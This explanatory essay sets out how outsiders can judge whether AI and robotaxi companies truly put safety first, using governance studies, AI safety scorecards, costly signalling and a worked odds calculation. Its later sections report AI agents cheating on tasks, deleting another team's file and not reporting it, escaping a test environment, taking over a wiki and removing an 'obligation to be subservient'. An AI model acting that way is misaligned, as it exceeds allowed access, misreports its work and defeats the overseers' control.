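Most of this research counts injuries to workers, such as cuts, falls and strains, which may have little to do with rare disasters. Before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, BP had taken its low rate of worker injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe, according to the panel that later reviewed them. Injury rates are even less useful for judging an AI developer, because hardly anyone gets hurt in the office. But an outsider can still adapt the question about the busy Friday by asking a researcher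 what happens to people who report a worrying test result two days before a release.

### Voluntary programmes with and without an outside check

Many companies join industry programmes that promise higher standards than the law requires. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In its early years, the programme required no outside audit and had no explicit penalties for members who ignored the codes.

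*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared toxic emissions at about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each facility's size and industry. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly, so membership was, if anything, a bad sign. The companies with the worst records may have had the most to gain from joining. That would explain why members polluted more, but not why they then improved more slowly.

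Later work by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggests that the programme had some benefit. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents at a plant by more than two-thirds. However, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Both estimates rely on statistical methods that approximate an experiment, so neither is certain. If both are right, the reason may be that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Outsiders can ask of any voluntary pledge who would be harmed if the company broke it.

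In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Sites had to pass an audit by an independent firm to be certified. Using certification records and US government data on workplace injuries, the researchers found that safer sites were more likely to seek certification. After certification, injuries and illnesses also fell by about 20 per cent compared with similar uncertified sites.

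| | Responsible Care, early years | OHSAS 18001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who joined? | Companies that polluted more than their peers | Sites that already had fewer injuries |
| Who checked? | The members themselves | An independent auditor |
| What happened afterwards? | Slower progress on pollution, but probably fewer accidents | About 20 per cent fewer injuries and illnesses |

The two programmes covered different harms in different industries, so the auditors may not explain the whole difference in results. A site that chooses to get certified may also be making other improvements that year, and employers record their own injuries. The certificate is still useful to an outsider because certified sites tend to be safer and tend to improve.

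Outsiders can learn less from a company's having a safety management system where the law requires one, as it does for American airlines. For AI developers, the comparison supports asking who chooses the external auditor promised in the September 2026 accord, what the auditor may inspect, and whether a company can fail the audit.

### Committees, pay and recalls

Few studies appear to isolate the effect of a board safety committee. The nearest evidence again comes from the banks. Among the 85 banks in the smaller sample, Aebi and colleagues found that having a risk committee was associated with share returns about 31 percentage points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a committee was associated with better returns than having none only if it met at least seven times that year. The average was about four.

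Only about 20 of the banks had such a committee, and the pattern was not statistically reliable in every version of the analysis, so seven meetings should not be treated as a rule. But the pattern suggests that an outsider who finds a safety committee in a company's annual filing should also check how often it met.

Product recalls are another possible outcome to measure, but a high number can mean either that a company's products are dangerous or that it is quick to admit faults. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball, Post and Ketchen, 2021) examined more than 4,000 recalls by medical product companies. Companies with women on the board announced recalls for the most serious defects about 28 days sooner, and made more recalls for minor defects, where managers have more discretion. The additional recalls probably reflected more caution. Companies that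 appoint women to their boards may differ in other ways, so the study does not establish that the directors caused the difference. For an outsider, the delay between finding a fault and announcing it is a better measure than the number of recalls.

The evidence on pay shows more clearly what increases danger than what reduces it. Stock options reward an executive if the share price rises but cost the executive nothing if it falls. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have product recalls, and had more of them. The link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had been in the job a long time. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a related finding that mortgage lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the total pay for top executives made loans that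 were less likely to default.

Pressure to meet short-term profit targets also seems to affect safety. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them easily. Managers close to the target probably increased workloads or cut spending on safety. The researchers couldn't observe those decisions directly, but the pattern would be hard to explain if safety always came first. An investor in a listed robotaxi company could watch for similar signs near the end of a quarter.

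None of these studies shows that adding a safety goal to a bonus formula, as Boeing has done, makes products safer.

Disclosure may itself improve safety. A 2010 law required listed American companies that own mines to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although the mine regulator already published the same records on its website. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, found that injuries at those mines then fell by about 13 per cent compared with mines outside the rule. Putting the figures where investors would see them seems to have changed how managers behaved. This supports publishing safety figures only when someone outside the company has collected them, as the mine inspectors did.

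### Scorecards of AI companies

Several groups now score AI developers on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards, using what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17 per cent on that promise, and 11 of them scored zero.

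A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it, perhaps because its security staff prefer not to describe their defences, would get the same zero as a company with no defences. Marking a company down for silence is reasonable when it has made a promise to the public, but the score measures how well outsiders can verify that promise, not how likely the weights are to be stolen.

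For the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on the dangers of advanced AI, a panel of outside experts grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

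One of the six areas, current harms, includes test results for the companies' models. The rest depends largely on published policies, news reports and the companies' answers to a survey. Experts judge how much each item matters, and a panel that worried less about extreme risks would have given different grades. The index is still a convenient way to find out what a company has and has not published. The gap between a C+ and a D is also wide enough to justify questions.

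Nobody appears to have shown that a high score on either scorecard predicts less harm. OpenAI came first on one and shared the top grade on the other, but its models hacked Hugging Face seven months after the December edition. One incident cannot prove a scorecard wrong, and a more open company may look more dangerous because outsiders hear about more of its failures.

To test the scorecards properly, researchers would need to record the scores first, then count serious incidents at every company over the next few years, using a single definition of "serious incident". California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which could eventually supply some of the data. But the state will anonymise its public summaries, so outsiders may not be able to match incidents to companies.

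### Two Google models

Even a good score for a company may be weak evidence about the particular product a buyer is considering. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests on AI models. One test, described in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

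According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, the worst result of all.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
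| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models are almost 55 percentage points apart, whereas Google's best model and OpenAI's are only about 7 points apart. Google has one board, one set of executives and one published safety framework, so an outsider could not have found the cause of the gap between its two models by studying its governance. Anthropic's two models differ by 10 points, so upgrading within one company can matter more than switching companies.

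The developer's name is of some use as a guide. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and TechRadar's report, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), also presents the result as one about those two companies' newest models. Someone who knew only who made each model would have done well to pick one of theirs. But the ranking depends on the hazard. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

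The figures also have a margin of error. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be smaller than it looks. A margin of that size could not explain the gap between the two Google models.

Gray Swan also has a conflict of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI's model ranked first in its tests. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It publishes the results for each model but keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which is sensible but makes the tests harder for others to repeat. Nothing suggests that the results are biased, but a buyer could look for a second source before relying on the exact ranking.

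Britain's AI Security Institute has measured cheating separately. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope of a test or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An automated monitor read the models' reasoning and actions, and the institute treats its figures as minimums because the monitor could miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that training techniques substantially affect how much a model cheats, and that capability is not the only cause. This fits the Google results, since a company can train two models differently under the same safety policy.

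A buyer would do well to ask for test results on the exact model and version on offer. Given the spread in results, an investor or regulator could ask Google who approved the release of Gemini 3.8 Flash, whether that person had seen comparable results, and whether anyone had objected.

### How well each signal transfers

The ratings below are judgements about the studies in this section. "Transfer" means how well a finding should apply to companies that make robotaxis, aircraft, spacecraft, drones or advanced AI.

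| Signal | Strength of evidence | Where it comes from | Likely transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk officer reports to the board | Weak: a large effect, but only seven banks | US banks | Moderate, because safety staff face a similar conflict with the chief executive |
| The risk officer has high rank and pay, and an active board committee | Moderate: 72 companies over 16 years | US banks | Moderate, but the outcome was shareholders' losses |
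| Staff believe management puts safety first, measured before accidents | Good evidence of a modest link | Many industries, mostly for worker injuries | Good for factories and depots, weaker for rare disasters and AI |
| The company has joined a voluntary programme without outside checks | Moderate, but mixed: more pollution, fewer accidents | US chemical plants | Good as a warning about AI pledges |
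| An independent auditor has certified the safety management system | Moderate | US workplaces | Good for factories, untested for AI |
| The board's safety committee meets often | Weak: about 20 committees | US banks | Uncertain |
| Executives hold many stock options or are close to missing a profit target | Moderate, as a sign of danger | Listed US companies | Good for listed companies |
| The company scores well on an AI safety scorecard | Good for disclosure, none yet for harm avoided | AI developers | Direct for disclosure only |
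| A particular model does well in an independent test | Good for the behaviour tested | AI models | Poor for the same company's other models |

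## Combining the signals into a judgement

After these checks, an outsider usually has evidence on both sides. A company may have a well-known safety chief, a delayed launch and a frank incident report to its credit, while a former manager insists it once skipped a safety review. The three good signs don't deserve equal weight, because a careless company could easily have produced some of them but would have struggled to produce others.

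### Why a delay is better evidence than a title

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asked how employers can choose between applicants whose ability they can't observe. Any applicant can claim to be able. Education takes time and money, so it can separate able applicants from the rest, but only if able applicants need less time or money to get it.

In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group a half. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a set level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is 1.5 units, the less productive workers would spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't bother. The more productive ones spend 0.75 to gain 1, so the employer can tell the groups apart. The employer learns nothing if the level is half a unit, because everyone reaches it, or if it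 is 2.5 units, because nobody does.

A costly signal of safety has to cost more for a company that lacks the priority it claims. Suppose public trust is worth $4 million to a robotaxi company. A six-week delay for more tests would cost a careful company $3 million, because it left room in its schedule and values avoiding crashes. The same delay would cost a careless company $6 million, because it has promised firm dates and sees no benefit in more tests. Only the careful company would delay. But both would pay $500,000 for a safety chief, and both would give $3 million to a road safety charity, so even an expensive gesture may not show which company is careful.

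Publishing an unfavourable report in full can also meet that test. Any company that does so loses some reputation, but one that hasn't fixed the problem also gives regulators a description of what it is still doing wrong.

A pledge rarely shows whether safety affects a company's decisions. All the AI companies that Wang and colleagues scored had signed the same White House promises, yet Apple scored 13 per cent and OpenAI 83, so outsiders could not have used the signatures to distinguish high scorers from low ones. Pledges can still have some value. The job applicants Spence wrote about enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but AI developers release one model after another, so a broken promise can hurt them later if people notice it.

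Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to estimate what a delay costs a company. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model's properties and risks in April 2026 but withheld the model from general release because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences first. It released a public version with added safeguards on 9 June, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Anthropic presumably gave up nine weeks of public sales, but announcing a model too powerful to release also attracts attention and customers, so the delay may have cost less than it appears. An investor could ask what revenue Anthropic had expected in those weeks.

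A delay that somebody else imposes is much weaker evidence. OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A company that cared only about speed would probably have complied too.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, groups costly signals by how the sender incurs the cost. A public promise harms the sender only if the sender breaks it. A testing laboratory costs money at the start, and some investments, such as research into interpretable models, may later earn their cost back. Other signals, such as OpenAI's monitoring, require continuing payments. These are especially useful to outsiders, who can check each year whether the company is still making them.

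Signals also become weaker evidence as they age. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which analyses promises between states, gives two reasons. The sender's intentions may change, and the potential gain may grow until the original sacrifice looks trivial. Both can happen at a company. A delay that costs $10 million is a serious sacrifice for a start-up but not for a company worth a trillion dollars, and new executives may not share the priorities of those who accepted it.

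### Turning evidence into odds

An outsider can combine signals by multiplying odds. They first define the claim narrowly enough to be true or false, for example "the head of safety could hold back a launch that the chief executive wanted". They then estimate how probable the claim is before looking at any evidence about the company. A probability of 30 per cent means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

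Each signal then gets a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if safety has real priority than if it does not. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, a higher one raises the odds, and a lower one reduces them:

final odds = starting odds × first ratio × second ratio × …

To turn odds back into a probability, the outsider divides them by one plus the odds.

Cedar, an invented robotaxi company, has a named safety chief. Its records show that it delayed a launch by six weeks and lost revenue as a result. It has also published a candid report about a car that braked late. But a former manager has testified under oath, with supporting emails, that Cedar launched an earlier software version without the safety review its own rules required.

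All the numbers below are illustrative judgements. The studies of banks, factories and chemical plants give some idea of which signals deserve weight, but these ratios don't come from them.

| Evidence about Cedar | Probability if safety has real priority | Probability if it does not | Ratio | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 30% |
| Named safety chief | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 32% |
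| Documented costly delay | 30% | 10% | 3 | 59% |
| Candid report after an incident | 40% | 20% | 2 | 74% |
| Sworn evidence of a bypassed review | 6% | 20% | 0.3 | 46% |

The four ratios multiply to 1.98, so the evidence roughly doubles the starting odds, from 0.43 to 0.85. The order of the rows does not affect the final odds.

To find the ratio that matters most, the outsider can remove each one in turn. The estimate would be 44 per cent without the safety chief, 30 per cent without the report, 22 per cent without the delay and 74 per cent without the testimony. The testimony has the largest effect, so the outsider should check it first. If a second witness described another bypassed review, the combined ratio might fall to 0.1 and the estimate to 22 per cent. If records showed that the review had taken place but somebody had misfiled it, the ratio might rise to 0.8 and the estimate to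 69 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. With the same evidence, someone who began at 15 per cent would end at 26 per cent, and someone who began at 50 per cent would end at 66 per cent. Two people who disagree about Cedar can use the method to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about robotaxi companies in general. They should treat 46 per cent as the middle of a wide range.

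The table also shows why lacking a safety chief can be stronger evidence than having one. If 99 per cent of companies that give safety real priority have a safety chief, and 90 per cent of other companies do, then having one has a ratio of only 1.1 (99/90), while lacking one has a ratio of 0.1 (1/10). The second ratio is fragile, since it would rise to 0.3 if the 99 per cent were 97, but it gives an outsider good reason to ask why a large company has nobody in the post.

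### Counting one event twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds new information. Suppose Cedar's delay and its report both came from the same incident. Once Cedar had kept its cars off the road for six weeks, it had to explain why, and a company without the priority would probably have published an explanation too. If the delay and the report together have a ratio of only 3, the combined ratio for all four pieces of evidence is 0.99. The outsider's estimate then falls from 46 per cent to about 30 per cent, where it started.

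An outsider could also double-count the signals from OpenAI's second training pause of 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on 20 September an agent in a test environment found a way to send queries to a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant to keep it off the internet. Five days later OpenAI published a technical report, admitted that the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls" and paused training of its most advanced models. The candid report, the admission and the costly pause could look like three separate good signs, but they all came from one escape.

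That escape is also evidence against the company, because it happened a month after OpenAI announced stronger controls. The pause came while lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI developers to slow down, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story. A company under that pressure might have paused whatever its priorities, so this pause deserves less credit than an unprompted one. It still deserves some, because OpenAI stopped expensive work and said it expected to have to do so again.

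The remedy is to sort the evidence by event before assigning any ratios. For each further item from the same event, the outsider should ask how much more probable it is at a careful company than at a careless one, given everything already counted. Often it is hardly more probable.

### Treating silence as good news

For several weeks in the summer of 2026, outsiders had no reason to suspect that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’ and need for more transparency* (Satter, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials knew about the takeover but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

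The rules also did not clearly require OpenAI to disclose the incident. The EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki that agents had filled with about 18,000 posts does not fit cleanly into either category.

Companies often say nothing about risks or safeguards, which limits how much outsiders can conclude from silence. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives companies an average of 32 per cent for disclosing risks, and only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, acknowledges that security justifies some silence.

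An outsider can work out a ratio for silence from the figures used for Cedar. Suppose half of all companies, careful or not, have had a serious incident, and that 40 per cent of the careful companies that had one published a candid report, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Then 80 per cent of all careful companies and 90 per cent of all the others have published nothing, so silence has a ratio of about 0.9. If the outsider knows that an incident took place, the ratio falls to 0.75. Silence counts against the company in both cases. Before assigning any ratio, an outsider should find out what the company had to report, to whom, and by when.

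### Companies that learn which signals count

Spence distinguished signals, which people can alter, from indices such as age, which they can't. Nearly everything an outsider checks about a company is a signal. Once investors reward candid incident reports, careless companies will hire people to write them. If the share of careless companies that publish one rises from 20 to 36 per cent, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.1, and the report is no stronger evidence than the safety chief. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how hard each signal is to fake and how bad incentives change its meaning.

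*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which an organisation discloses information or meets formal targets without becoming much safer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses a related worry, "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change.

The best remedy is for outsiders to choose what they examine. Cedar will have its best example of a delayed launch ready for a regulator who asks for one, but she could instead pick three launches from last year's list and ask for the complete files within a week. To be ready for that, Cedar would have had to prepare every launch for inspection, which is close to what she wants. Journalists and investors, who can't demand files, can favour records made before a signal became fashionable. They can also compare documents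 written by different departments for different readers, because a misleading account is harder to keep consistent across a safety report, a contract and a securities filing. An independent audit helps if the company doesn't control which cases the auditor examines.

### When openness looks like failure

In September 2026 OpenAI published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, used the headline to highlight an agent that had removed an "obligation to be subservient". *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) had already warned that readers may take a documented risk as a sign of negligence. Later that month Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A developer that kept no records of its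 agents' actions would have had far fewer incidents to investigate.

Suppose two developers each have 50 incidents in a year. One finds 40 and publishes them all, while the other finds ten and publishes two. Judged by published incidents alone, the first looks 20 times as dangerous.

An outsider can correct for this by separately estimating how likely a careful company was to have such an incident and how likely it was to publish the incident once it had happened. An incident with a ratio of 0.5 and a voluntary disclosure with a ratio of 2 would cancel out. The disclosure deserves less credit if it followed a leak. OpenAI promised its framework on the day it confirmed the wiki incident, so the first six reports deserve less credit than they would have in July. Even a long list of incidents may be incomplete. The research firm Transluce attributed further hacking attempts that September to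 agents apparently from OpenAI, and OpenAI had not confirmed them.

Comparisons between companies are fairer when they use harms that would become public anyway, such as deaths, recalls and damage to other organisations. Mandatory reporting would help more. CSET has proposed a regime that specifies which details companies must record about each AI incident, so open and secretive companies would have to provide the same information.

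### A checklist in order of value

The order reflects how hard each item is to fake and how directly it bears on a decision.

| | What to establish | Raises the estimate | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What happened when safety staff opposed a launch that a senior executive wanted? | The launch waited or changed, and dated records show why | Somebody bypassed the review, or overruled the staff without giving a reason |
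| 2 | Has the company accepted a costly delay? | It chose to delay before anyone was hurt | A regulator ordered the delay, or the product wasn't ready |
| 3 | Who can override an objection, and who decides whether a review applies? | Named people, who must give written reasons | The executive who wants the launch decides both |
| 4 | How does the company report its own failures? | Promptly, with the decisions as well as the faults | After a leak, with only technical causes |
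| 5 | Who sets the safety staff's pay and can dismiss them? | Someone who gains nothing from the launch | The manager of the launch |
| 6 | How long did reviewers have with the final version? | Long enough to repeat the important tests | A few days, with the date already promised |
| 7 | What do insiders describe? | Specific decisions that a colleague or document confirms | Repeated, specific accounts of ignored warnings |
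| 8 | What can the board do, and who briefs it? | It can halt a launch and hears from safety staff directly | It meets rarely and hears only from executives |
| 9 | What has the company bound itself to do? | A clear trigger and consequence that an outsider can enforce | It dropped a promise shortly before the promise would have applied |
| 10 | Does it have a safety chief, pledges and good scores? | Very slightly | Noticeably, if a large company has no safety chief |

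Few outsiders will be able to fill in every row. A clear answer in the first row is worth more than favourable answers in the last three, and an unused veto doesn't count as an answer in the first row.

### How sure is sure enough

The estimate becomes useful once somebody has a decision to make. An outsider can make two mistakes, trusting a company that doesn't deserve it or doubting one that does. It makes sense to act on the company's claim only if its probability exceeds this threshold:

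cost of wrongly trusting ÷ (cost of wrongly trusting + cost of wrongly doubting)

The costs below are again invented, and only their proportions matter.

| | Decision about Cedar | Cost of wrongly trusting | Cost of wrongly doubting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to stop inspecting each launch independently | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Investor | Whether to buy shares at a price that assumes no serious accident | 3 | 2 | 60% |
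| Job candidate | Whether to join the safety team | 2 | 3 | 40% |

The regulator sets a high threshold because wrongly trusting Cedar could injure people who never agreed to the risk, while an unnecessary inspection wastes a few weeks. The investor can lose money by wrongly trusting Cedar or by wrongly doubting it. The candidate would rather spend a few months in a powerless job and then leave than miss a job she wants, so her threshold is lower than the investor's. A candidate whose visa depended on the employer might reasonably set hers above the investor's.

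At 46 per cent, the regulator keeps inspecting, the investor stays out at that price, and the candidate accepts. At 30 per cent, only the candidate's decision changes, so before she signs she should find out whether Cedar's delay and its report came from the same incident. If they did, she could ask a future colleague about a different launch that the safety team changed. A specific answer that somebody else confirmed might double the odds, which would bring her estimate back to 46 per cent.
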